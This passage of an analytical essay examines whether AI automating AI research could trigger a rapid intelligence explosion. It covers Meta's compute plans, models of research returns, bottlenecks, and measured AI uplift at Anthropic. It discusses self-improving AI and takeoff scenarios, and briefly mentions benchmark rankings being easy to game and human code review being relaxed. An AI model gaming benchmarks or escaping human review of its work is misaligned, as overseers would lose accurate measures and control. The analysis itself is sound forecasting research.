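A year earlier, in another interview with Patel, also titled *Mark Zuckerberg*, Zuckerberg had predicted that companies would run short of energy before money. A large data centre then used perhaps 150 megawatts, and he said nobody had built one that used a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear power plant. New power plants and transmission lines need permits and take many years. He expected somebody to build a gigawatt data centre eventually, but not within the next year. Because of these physical constraints, he did not consider a runaway increase in intelligence particularly likely.

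Construction has since sped up a great deal. In October 2026, *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026) described Meta's AI infrastructure as growing past five gigawatts, though that figure covers the whole company rather than one site. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Meta expects capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, about twice the $72.2 billion it spent in 2025.

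Zuckerberg writes in his August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, that the United States has too few electricians, carpenters and construction workers to meet demand, and that China can build energy capacity faster. CBS News' *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence* describes intense public opposition to data centres. In a September 2026 interview with the newsletter Sources, Zuckerberg said speculative property developers were making the backlash worse. In his essay, he contrasts them with companies that invest in a community for the long term.

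Companies deal with long lead times by ordering early. In late 2025, Meta was deciding whether to spend what Zuckerberg loosely called $100 billion or $200 billion on infrastructure for models he had not yet seen. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recalls in NDTV's *Mark Zuckerberg Took $200 Billion AI Bet Before Knowing It Would Work* that it was "not clear at all" whether the investment would succeed.

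Construction time therefore limits a company most when it hasn't foreseen how much computing power it will want. If automated researchers suddenly made chips ten times more valuable, Meta could not quickly build ten times as many data centres. For the first year or two, it would have only the hardware it already owned or had ordered. This supports Zuckerberg's claim that hardware could not keep up with a fast takeoff, but chips that companies had already ordered for other reasons would keep arriving during the takeoff.

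### More ideas than tests

Zuckerberg's best evidence came from Meta's advertising business. He told Patel about a project, begun a few years earlier, to automate experiments on how Meta ranks advertisements. AI would study every experiment that engineers had ever run on the advertising system and propose new ones. But the people on the team already had more good ideas than they could test. They lacked compute and groups of users to test on. Each test needed hundreds of thousands or millions of people to give a statistically significant result.

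Extra ideas can still help a team that cannot run extra tests, because it can be more selective about which ideas it tests. How much they help depends on how well the team can tell good ideas from bad ones before testing them. The following illustration uses invented numbers.

Suppose a team can run 100 tests and has 1,000 ideas, so it tests the 10% that look best. AI then adds 9,000 ideas of the same average quality, and the team tests the best 1%. Assume that the quality of ideas follows a bell curve (a normal distribution), and measure it in standard deviations above the average idea. The average quality of the ideas tested is then

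Q = r × φ(z) / p.

Here *p* is the share of ideas the team tests, *z* is the cut-off on the standard bell curve above which that share lies, and φ(*z*) is the curve's height there. The correlation between predicted and true quality, *r*, is 1 if the team ranks ideas perfectly and 0 if its predictions are useless.

| Correlation between predicted and true quality | Average quality with 1,000 ideas | Average quality with 10,000 ideas | Gain |
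|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 2.67 | 0.91 |
| 0.6 | 1.05 | 1.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With perfect ranking, ten times as many ideas raise the average quality of what the team tests by 0.91 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.3, the gain is only 0.27. That team would gain more by improving its predictions, since raising the correlation to 0.6 would add 0.53 with no new ideas. Matching that with extra ideas alone would take about 170,000 of them.

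On the same assumptions, a correlation of 0.3 means picking the better of two random ideas about 60% of the time. Wen and colleagues' trained system scored 64% on unpublished AI research ideas, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4, and 77% on published ones, which corresponds to about 0.75. Because this range is so wide, how much AI research would gain from a large number of new ideas is very uncertain.

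Zuckerberg set a stricter condition, telling Patel that AI would not be even marginally useful for this work until its average idea was better than all the human ideas the team already had room to test. This would be wrong if the team could rank ideas perfectly. Even if the 9,000 AI ideas were on average one standard deviation worse than the human ones, some would still be excellent, and the average quality of the 100 ideas tested would rise from 1.75 to 1.96.

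But with a correlation of 0.3, Zuckerberg's condition nearly holds. If the team ranked all 10,000 ideas without regard to who proposed them, about 80 of the 100 tests would go to AI ideas. The average quality of the tested ideas would fall from 0.53 to about zero, so the team would have been better off without the AI. The team could prevent this by marking down every AI idea, but then it would test almost none of them.

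The bell curve may understate how valuable the best ideas are. Wang compares AI research to digging for diamonds rather than building a skyscraper, according to the Chinese outlet 虎嗅网, in *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026). He means that value follows a power law, with a few ideas worth far more than the rest. If ideas at least ten times as valuable were a hundred times as rare, going from the best 10% to the best 1% would make the average tested idea 3.2 times as valuable. But the team would have to recognise the best ideas before testing them, and truly new ideas may be the hardest to judge in advance.

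### Testing advertisements and testing models

A rule of thumb in statistics shows why tests on people need such large groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in how many people click on an advertisement, a company needs about

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

people in each of two groups, where *p* is now the usual share who click and *d* is the change in that share. If 1% of people normally click and a new ranking method raises this to 1.05%, each group needs about 630,000 people. Meta's 3.5 billion users would be enough for about 2,800 such tests at once, if nobody took part in two. If the method raised the share only to 1.01%, there would be room for about 110.

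AI researchers rarely face this limit. To compare two ways of training a model, they can train one model each way and test both on the same questions, which they can reuse in later experiments. The main expense is training the models. AI researchers also look for larger improvements. Under the formula, a change ten times as large needs a hundredth as many people, and some improvements to AI training have cut the compute required by a factor of three or more.

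So the shortage of compute in Zuckerberg's example also applies to most AI research, but the shortage of users does not. Even for compute the comparison is imperfect, because AI researchers can often try an idea on a much smaller model first, while an advertising team that shrinks its test can no longer detect the effect it is looking for.

AI could speed up research on coding and algorithms long before it speeds up the design of consumer products, because a computer can check whether a program works, but only people can show whether an assistant is pleasant to talk to. Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta judged its models mainly by how much value people got from its assistant. He said that optimising for public rankings had misled the company, because they often test a narrow set of things that most people don't use the product for, and many are easy to game. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had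 just released, stood 35th on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and he said his team could easily tune a version to come near the top.

### The forecast about code

In the same interview, Zuckerberg predicted that AI would write most of the code for Meta's AI research within 12 to 18 months, which means between April and October 2026. He was talking about the work on Llama, though Patel published the interview under a title that extends the prediction to most of Meta's code. Zuckerberg had in mind agents that could take a goal, run tests, find problems and write better code than the average very good engineer on the team.

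The forecast was about right for at least one leading company. Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code by the second quarter of 2026, though that does not show that the code was better than a very good engineer's.

The evidence from Meta is less direct. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote in a public letter, which VentureBeat reprinted, that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves and that the improvement was "slow for now, but undeniable." That September, he explained in Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab* that a team had used a version of Llama 4 to build an agent that improved parts of Facebook's algorithm. Some of the agent's changes were the kind that would earn a mid-level engineer a promotion, but they made up a small share of all improvements to Facebook and Instagram.

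That agent was improving Facebook rather than Llama, so it was at most an early step towards AI that improves itself. Five months after the forecast, Meta still had far to go. It is unclear whether AI wrote most of the code for Meta's research by October 2026.

Anthropic's experience fits Zuckerberg's wider argument, because AI took over most of the coding there without causing a comparable jump in the pace of AI progress. But this is only a partial test, because people who expect a fast takeoff think it will begin when AI can do all of AI research, including choosing what to try.

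### The August 2026 essay

By August 2026, Zuckerberg was treating self-improving AI as a practical concern. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he writes that people will be able to use superintelligence within the next few years. He argues that once AI systems can improve themselves, any company that does not give them substantial compute to do so will fall behind. He adds that such a system could in theory get at least 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt.

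This weakens his earlier objection, because if software can make each gigawatt 100 times as productive, a company can get a very large increase in capability without waiting for new power plants. At the rates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues list, a hundredfold gain would take two to four years, and if it took four, it would not be a sudden jump. Zuckerberg gives no date for the gain and no reason for choosing that number.

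Zuckerberg worries that one self-improving system could command more intelligence than everyone else combined. With a hundredfold advantage in efficiency, it would need only about 1% of the world's compute. But according to the same essay, rivals copy innovations within months, though even a two-month lead is very valuable. If copying stayed that quick, a hundredfold advantage would not last. It would last longer if the company kept its methods secret or if the system improved faster than others could copy it.

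Zuckerberg proposes building enough compute to stay competitive in self-improvement while people direct the large majority of it towards their own goals. He points out that compute will always be finite, however intelligent AI becomes, so using it for one purpose leaves less for others. Meta's research agents would compete for chips with its experiments and the billions of people it wants to serve. The speed of Meta's research would depend partly on how its managers divided the chips.

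### Why Llama 4 fell behind

Meta had already experienced the effects of a poor division. Llama 4 got a lukewarm reception in April 2025, although Meta had plenty of chips and a research group more than a decade old. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, gave his explanation in *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (Kantrowitz, 2026).

According to Bosworth, an AI company needs some people to build the current model, others to work on the next improvement and others to explore new approaches. Meta put everything it had into Llama 3, including ideas it should have kept for later models. When work on Llama 4 began, Meta had no exploratory research to draw on. It was behind on reasoning, where a model works through a problem at length before answering, and on mixture of experts, a design that saves compute by using only part of the model for each token.

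Zuckerberg's remarks at the time give some support to this account. In April 2024 he told Patel that Meta had to choose between training a Llama 3 model for longer and starting to test ideas for Llama 4, and he thought it had struck a reasonable balance. He also said that Meta was not yet making smaller versions of the models because all its chips were being used to train the largest one.

Meta expected to own 350,000 chips by the end of that year, but it used many of its chips to select posts and videos for Facebook and Instagram. The two clusters it used to train large models had about 22,000 to 24,000 chips each. A company with a lot of compute can therefore have too little for exploratory research, and buying more does not help if the extra chips go to the next product. More AI researchers might not help either if managers assign them all to the current model.

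Bosworth was describing, in hindsight, a failure at a company he helps to run, and his account leaves room for other causes. He told Kantrowitz that Zuckerberg then focused on getting the AI team all the compute and researchers it needed, which suggests that it had lacked both. Meta changed its chips, staff and priorities at about the same time, so nobody can say how much each change contributed to the recovery.

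### Building a new laboratory

In April 2025, Zuckerberg asked Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, for advice. Witman reports that Wang replied two days after their first call with a long memo, whose first principle was that Meta did not need many people, only very good ones. Meta took a 49% stake in Scale AI in a deal worth $14 billion, according to Core Memory, and Wang joined Meta in June to lead its new Superintelligence Labs.

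Meta offered some researchers hundreds of millions of dollars. Zuckerberg told The Information in July 2025 that such pay was quite small compared with Meta's investment in data centres. A package of $100 million would be about 0.14% of Meta's capital spending for that year. He also implied that Meta could offer more compute per researcher than its rivals, so the chips helped attract talent.

Meta used its money to recruit people quickly, but the models took much longer. 虎嗅网 reports that the deal for Scale AI took five or six weeks. The laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Muse Wonder, the first that Meta describes as competitive with the best, followed in October, sixteen months after Wang arrived. Wang explains that the laboratory had to build its technical systems and prepare data before it could train a frontier model from start to finish, which itself takes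 many months. AI agents can shorten the programming involved, but they do less to shorten the training.

Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, is an even clearer example. The team started in February and built a prototype in one to two weeks, then spent seven months making the agent reliable. They listed more than 100 abilities, tested each one and trained the model where it fell short. Having AI build the prototype instantly would have shortened development by at most two weeks, or about 6%. AI could also speed up the testing and training, but somebody would still have to decide when the agent was good enough for the public.

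Anthropic ran into a similar problem when people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it. A company can relieve such a bottleneck by letting AI review more of the code, if it accepts the risk. Zuckerberg and Wang have tried to reduce the layers of management between researchers and the people who set priorities, which are another source of delay. 虎嗅网 reports that more than 200 researchers answer directly to Wang. This may speed up decisions, but no manager can follow 200 people's work closely, and the problem would get worse if each of them directed dozens of agents.

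Companies also slow themselves down deliberately. OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026 for security reasons, not for lack of chips, data or staff. If more capable systems are also more dangerous, such restrictions could become more common, and they would then slow AI research most when it might otherwise accelerate.

Competition puts pressure on companies to release models quickly. Zuckerberg warns that delaying the release of American models by even a month could cause the United States to lose its lead. He has nevertheless given Meta's board the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. If the board holds back a release, the public has to wait, but Meta's researchers could still use the model to build its successor. A company that wants to slow the research itself has to restrict training or internal use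 of the model, as OpenAI did with Astra.

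## The case that AI progress would accelerate despite these limits

The researchers who make the main arguments for an intelligence explosion accept that shortages of chips, data and time would slow it. They argue that progress could accelerate anyway, because better AI would increase the supply of research labour faster than improvements became harder to find.

### How better software multiplies researchers

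Suppose AI can do every task in AI research and a company's stock of chips is fixed. The AIs doing the research find a way to run an equally capable model on half the compute, so the same chips can now run twice as many of them. If this larger workforce finds the next improvement in less time than the smaller one took to find the first, progress is accelerating.

The improvement might instead reduce the compute needed to train a model. The company could then train a more capable model on the same chips, which would give it better AI researchers rather than more of them. Chan, Winter and colleagues treat the two cases alike. They assume that the effective workforce grows in proportion to training efficiency, though they call this potentially questionable.

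Earlier technologies also helped improve themselves. Faster computers ran better chip-design software, for example, but people still did much of the work, and their numbers grew slowly. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that after full automation, the AI workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years, even at today's rate of efficiency gains. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. The estimate is rough because the price of running a model of a given ability has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task, and cheaper hardware explains part of the fall. At those rates, a 100-fold increase would take between eight months and two years.

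They also ask what would happen if today's researchers were a tenth as numerous or worked at a tenth of the speed, and expect that AI progress would slow dramatically. But a tenfold cut in labour can slow progress by a much larger factor than a tenfold increase would speed it up. With the manufacturing elasticity and equal weights for compute and labour, a tenth of the labour would cut the pace to a quarter of today's, while ten times the labour would raise it only 2.4-fold.

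### Why r has to exceed 1

Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each one takes more work than the last. The returns to research effort, *r*, measure how quickly this happens. If cumulative research effort doubles, algorithmic efficiency doubles *r* times. With *A* for efficiency and *W* for all the work done so far, both relative to a starting point,

A = W^r.

For *A* to double, *W* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But after full automation, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

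2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

If *r* is 1, the extra work and the extra researchers cancel out, and every doubling takes equally long. If *r* is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last. If *r* is below 1, each takes longer and progress fades.

The table shows three rounds for a company that starts with 1,000 AI researchers and needs 100 days for its first doubling.

| Round | AI researchers | Researcher-days needed, r = 0.7 | Time, r = 0.7 | Researcher-days needed, r = 1.4 | Time, r = 1.4 |
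|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 days | 100,000 | 100 days |
| 2 | 2,000 | 269,000 | 135 days | 164,000 | 82 days |
| 3 | 4,000 | 725,000 | 181 days | 269,000 | 67 days |

Improvements get harder to find in both cases. With an *r* of 0.7, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce, and a fourth doubling would take 244 days, compared with 55 days with an *r* of 1.4.

Economists usually separate two effects that *r* combines. In the version Chan, Winter and colleagues use,

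growth rate of A = c × E^λ / A^β,

where *E* is the effective number of researchers and *c* is a constant. As in Whitfill and Wu's growth equation, *λ* allows for duplicated effort, while *β* (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. After full automation *E* is proportional to *A*, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). It rises over time only if *λ* is larger than *β*, which is the same as saying that *r* = *λ*/*β* is above 1.

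The table corresponds to a *λ* of 1, which means that doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of research. If they partly duplicate one another's work, *λ* is lower and the pace changes more gradually, but whether progress accelerates still depends on *r*. With a *λ* of 0.5 and an *r* of 1.4, for example, the third doubling would take 82 days instead of 67.

### What past research suggests about r

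One can estimate *r* before full automation by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research effort has grown. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) relies most on Epoch AI's analysis of computer vision, which measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. Training efficiency doubled about every nine months, and the central estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. An *r* of 1.4 implies that research effort doubled roughly every 13 months.

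Epoch AI's central estimates of *r* for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best use of limited resources), 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson roughly estimate an *r* of 4 for algorithms in general, because the typical algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year.

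They guess that *r* for AI is between 1 and 4, because these studies leave out some improvements made after the main training run and some new capabilities. But all the data come from periods when researchers had more computing power every year. They lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a future in which hardware is fixed, so their evidence is compatible with progress either accelerating or fading.

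Ho and Whitfill found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan, Winter and colleagues report the 90% intervals as 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. The first two include values below 1.

These estimates measure research effort by counting the people who published papers in each field, which misses researchers in neighbouring fields whose work also helped. If the number of uncounted researchers grew faster than the number counted, the true *r* is lower. Growth in compute is a bigger problem, because some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from extra chips. Ho and Whitfill's correction for this divides *r* by three, which would reduce their central values to between 0.4 and 0.6.

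Davidson and Houlden made a smaller correction in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, starting with the figure for computer vision and adjusting it step by step.

| Adjustment | Value of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting value for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also yields more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Companies also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
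| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer look for easy gains at new scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Some easy improvements are gone before full automation | 1.2 |

Each step involves judgement, and the final value is close enough to 1 that a different choice at a single step could reverse the conclusion. If they had divided by three for compute, as Ho and Whitfill did, and kept the other adjustments, the result would have been about 0.5.

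They justify the smaller correction by arguing that the most important experiments are close in size to the largest training runs. Companies have not been able to run more of these experiments over time, because the largest runs grew along with the supply of chips. This fits poorly with their own model, which sets the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour at 1. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of around zero when they counted near-frontier experiments.

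The estimates are also not fully independent. Both Forethought papers start from the same Epoch AI analysis, and Eth and Davidson co-wrote the 22-author paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues.

### How much faster progress could become

Chan, Winter and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's results across the three fields, which gave a *λ* of 1.40, a *β* of 1.01 and an *r* of about 1.4. With these values, each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. They assumed the first doubling would take 4.5 months, roughly today's pace. After about nine doublings, or a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

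They present this as what would happen if *r* stayed at that level and nothing else ran short. It also depends on the high *λ* of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers raises the pace 2.6-fold. The original version of this growth model assumes that *λ* is at most 1. If *λ* were 1 and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months. With the 0.6 that Davidson and Houlden use, it would take about three years.

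However, the calculation leaves out any jump in pace when AI takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden include one, using the scenario that Forethought put to its five interviewees, in which research labour grows 900-fold. They assume that this makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. The interviewees' answers implied a tenfold jump, or 28-fold when Forethought asked about each source of improvement separately. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because less capable AI would already have made some of the easier improvements.

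They then ran many simulations, drawing the initial jump, *r* and two other quantities at random from ranges they considered plausible. They estimated about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, including the growth in compute. They attribute half of that progress to software, so software alone would have to make six years' worth of its recent progress to match three years of overall progress. For comparison, about three years passed between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

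The 60% figure depends more on the initial jump than on *r*. A sixfold jump would fit six years of software progress into one year even without further acceleration, and about 60% of the jumps in the range considered are at least that large. At the median values, progress accelerates only slightly after the jump, with each doubling taking only 3% less time than the last.

The acceleration also would not last indefinitely, since a fixed stock of chips can do only so much however good the software is. Davidson and Houlden guess that training could still become between a million and 10 quadrillion (10^16) times more efficient from the point when AI research is first fully automated. In their model, *r* declines as software approaches this limit. If *r* starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 about a sixth of the way there on a logarithmic scale. They say they have little faith in the specific numbers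 and consider the distance to the limit especially uncertain.

### Whether research can be split among unlimited workers

In these models, adding researchers always speeds up progress. With a *λ* of 0.6, a thousand times as many researchers would raise the pace 63-fold, and a million times as many about 4,000-fold. The economist Phil Trammell argues that research cannot be divided in this way. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a July 2026 post about his work, explains that researchers usually infer an explosion from history. If algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown, the feedback loop should accelerate once AI supplies the research. A limit on parallel work adds another parameter, so that comparison is no longer enough to show whether the loop would accelerate.

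Past data might not have revealed such a limit. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that economists have tested these models on growth of a few per cent a year, far slower than an AI workforce might grow. They also note that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence. Amdahl's law implies that those steps limit how much extra workers can help.

AI researchers could also think faster, which shortens steps that extra workers cannot share. In Davidson and Houlden's model, having 30 times as many researchers raises the pace 2.8-fold, but making every researcher think 30 times as fast raises it 5.5-fold. Doing both raises it 15-fold. But faster thinking does not shorten experiments, so the researchers would also have to run quicker experiments or find a way to skip some.

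### The time it takes to go round the loop

If the *r* = 1.4 column of the table continued for ever, its infinitely many doubling times would add up to only about 556 days. In the model, efficiency would become infinite at that point, which mathematicians call a singularity. The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, but a model with a singularity could still describe part of a real explosion well.

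In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord shows that singular growth is harder than these models imply. The models treat improvement as continuous, but a real AI system must be designed, trained and deployed before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it never fell below a week, there could be at most 52 generations a year. Each would bring a finite improvement, so the total for the year could not be infinite.

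A singularity therefore requires generation times to shrink towards zero quickly enough that their sum is finite. If they were 100, 50, 25 days and so on, halving each time, infinitely many generations would fit into 200 days. If each was instead 100 days divided by the generation's number (100, 50, 33, 25 and so on), the times would still approach zero, but their sum would grow without limit and there would be no singularity.

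Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some loops, such as an agent rewriting its own scaffolding, can take seconds, but he expects their gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

Growth could be very fast without a singularity. Ord thinks progress might accelerate while AI shortens the loop, then settle at a high but constant growth rate, and finally level off. He warns that even a tenfold speed-up would be dangerous, since it would fit a decade of human-only progress into each year.

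*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model like those used for epidemics. Its reproduction number compares how much an improvement helps later research with how much harder further progress becomes. When this number is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows with each development cycle. In the simplest version of the model, extra compute or staff makes progress faster without changing the number. If it is 1.4, the effect can grow at most 1.4-fold per cycle, however quickly the researchers work. That limit works out to about 3.8-fold a year with three-month cycles and 1.4-fold a year with one-year cycles.

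Burtsev also finds that improvements spreading between companies could make the industry self-amplifying even if no single company is. Measuring *r* at one company could therefore miss part of the feedback loop.

### Shortening the training runs

Training a new model is probably the slowest step in the software loop, since a run can last three months or more. If progress became ten times as fast as today, efficiency would double about every two weeks. With three-month runs, each new model would then have to be about 100 times as efficient as the one before. To keep the gain between models the same as today, a company would have to cut the run to about nine days.

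AI systems doing AI research might be able to avoid training many new models from scratch by repeatedly improving one model with further training, better prompts or better scaffolding. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which individual techniques of this kind often improved performance in particular domains as much as using five times the training compute would, and occasionally as much as using about 100 times. But those are gains from single techniques, and Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that repeatedly improving the same base model may bring strongly diminishing returns.

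Companies could also use better algorithms to shorten training. In Eth and Davidson's example, algorithms make training 30 times more efficient. A company could then shorten a two-month run threefold, to about 20 days, and still have a tenfold gain left for a more capable model. They add that companies choose the length of a run partly by weighing the value of finishing early against the price of chips. If models went out of date within weeks, companies would choose shorter runs.

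Efficiency gains used to shorten training do not also make the model better. Davidson and Houlden allowed for this in one version of their simulation by using one extra doubling of software efficiency to halve training time whenever the pace of progress doubled. Their results hardly changed. This version assumes that training can keep getting shorter for as long as progress accelerates. Eth and Davidson think training runs could eventually approach zero length, while Ord expects them to reach a minimum.

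### If r is right but one input is fixed

Suppose that *r* is 1.4, as past data suggest, but that this figure depended on growth in compute as well as labour. If compute stops growing and has half the weight in research, *r* for labour alone is 0.7, which moves the company from the accelerating column of the table to the fading one. If labour has only a third of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, *r* falls to about 0.5, and each doubling takes up to twice as long as the last.

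If compute and labour are complements, a fixed stock of chips also limits the pace of progress. With the manufacturing elasticity and equal weights, unlimited labour could produce at most 5.7 years of software progress in a year. By Davidson and Houlden's measure that is 2.9 years of overall progress, so three years of progress in one, to which they give a 60% chance, would be impossible. It would still be possible if *ρ* were −0.2, the lowest value Davidson considers likely. At that value, ten years in one would take about 100,000 times today's research labour, even if ideas did not get harder to find.

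If people still have to do some of the research, Amdahl's law limits the pace however high *r* is. That limit could keep rising if AI took over more tasks. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite a mathematical model in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough could cause an explosion despite these bottlenecks. They also say there is little data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

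A shortage of data could keep progress in medicine slow but leave *r* above 1 for AI research. A minimum generation time would rule out a singularity but still allow progress to accelerate for a while.

Even with an *r* below 1, full automation could cause a burst of progress. Eth and Davidson describe a case in which *r* is 0.7 and software efficiency doubles every six months before automation, but the first doubling afterwards takes only one month. The next four doublings take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes roughly 30 times more efficient in about ten months. Progress would keep slowing and return to its old pace about 14 months after automation. The initial sixfold speed-up is slightly more than the manufacturing elasticity would allow.

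## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

AI does only part of AI research so far, but enough that companies can try to measure the effect. Their figures range from an eightfold increase in code to a rough doubling in the pace of progress. Broader measures tend to show smaller gains, partly because AI speeds up some research tasks much more than others.

### Code

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much code AI writes. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to the company's main codebase before February 2025, when Anthropic previewed its coding agent, Claude Code. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80%. Anthropic's leaders put the share at 90% or more, including scripts and experimental code.

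The eightfold rise in code per engineer followed four flat years. It began when Claude started running code itself and steepened when Claude could work alone for longer, so AI is the likely cause. But some of the extra code does little for research. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error to a thousandth of its former rate. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says nobody would otherwise have done this work, so the fixes did not speed up development of the next model by four years.

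Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The task has a fixed goal and can be scored quickly, and Anthropic warns against treating the result as a speed-up of real training. Cunningham and colleagues note that recent models generally beat people on optimisation problems of this kind but still fail most complex debugging problems.

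### Researchers' own estimates

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude extra work like the 800 fixes. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers reported an uplift of 1.4 to 2 times.

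Both results could be right, because Anthropic's researchers were using a model the company had not yet released. But people are poor judges of their own uplift. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 METR study in which AI made experienced software developers less productive. Anthropic thinks the true uplift in March was somewhat below four, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic had used in its February 2026 risk report, and concluded that it was weak evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

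Even an accurate figure for how much AI speeds up staff would not show how much it speeds up AI progress, because experiments still need chips. Anthropic has estimated that AI would double the overall pace only if uplift were roughly ten times what the company observed. Redwood Research is very sceptical of this estimate. Ten times the reported uplift would mean staff working about 40 times as fast, which Redwood thinks would far more than double the pace. It guesses that working five times as fast would be enough.

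### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works alone. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

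Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

Suppose researchers used to spend 26% of their working time on the tasks that Claude now leads. If those tasks now took no time and everything else stayed the same, a 100-day project would take 74 days, so research would go 100/74, or 1.35, times as fast. The real gain would be smaller, since people still have to supervise the work and the agents need chips.

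But Claude also helps with most of the other work. If AL3 tasks took up another 64 of the 100 days and now went twice as fast, the project would take 42 days, making it about 2.4 times faster. The index alone isn't enough to tell which estimate is closer. Its percentages also measure shares of work, not hours saved, and some of that work may be tasks people would otherwise have skipped.

Anthropic calculated the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to assess AI's work carries risks. The exact figure of 26% therefore deserves less confidence than the direction of the change.

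### The pace of capability

The broadest measure is how quickly AI models improve. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. It began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

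Both changes came before Claude wrote more than a few per cent of Anthropic's code. Epoch AI notes that the changes coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. AI capabilities can therefore grow faster for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research.

A change in pace is also hard to measure soon after it happens. In spring 2026, Anthropic estimated how much ECI growth had sped up, assuming different dates for the change. If the change came with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it came with Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, but that estimate depended on only about two months of progress.

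In September 2026, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, an outside research group, then saw the company's benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

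The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR compared the recent pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025 and estimated a speed-up of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration, though probably not all, to AI doing research.

These findings are compatible. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for more than half of the increase, AI alone has raised it to between 1.5 and 2 times its former level. That also fits the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which thezvi says put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in September. But METR's range is wide, and separating AI's contribution from that of extra chips and staff takes judgement. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

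### When the acceleration would sustain itself

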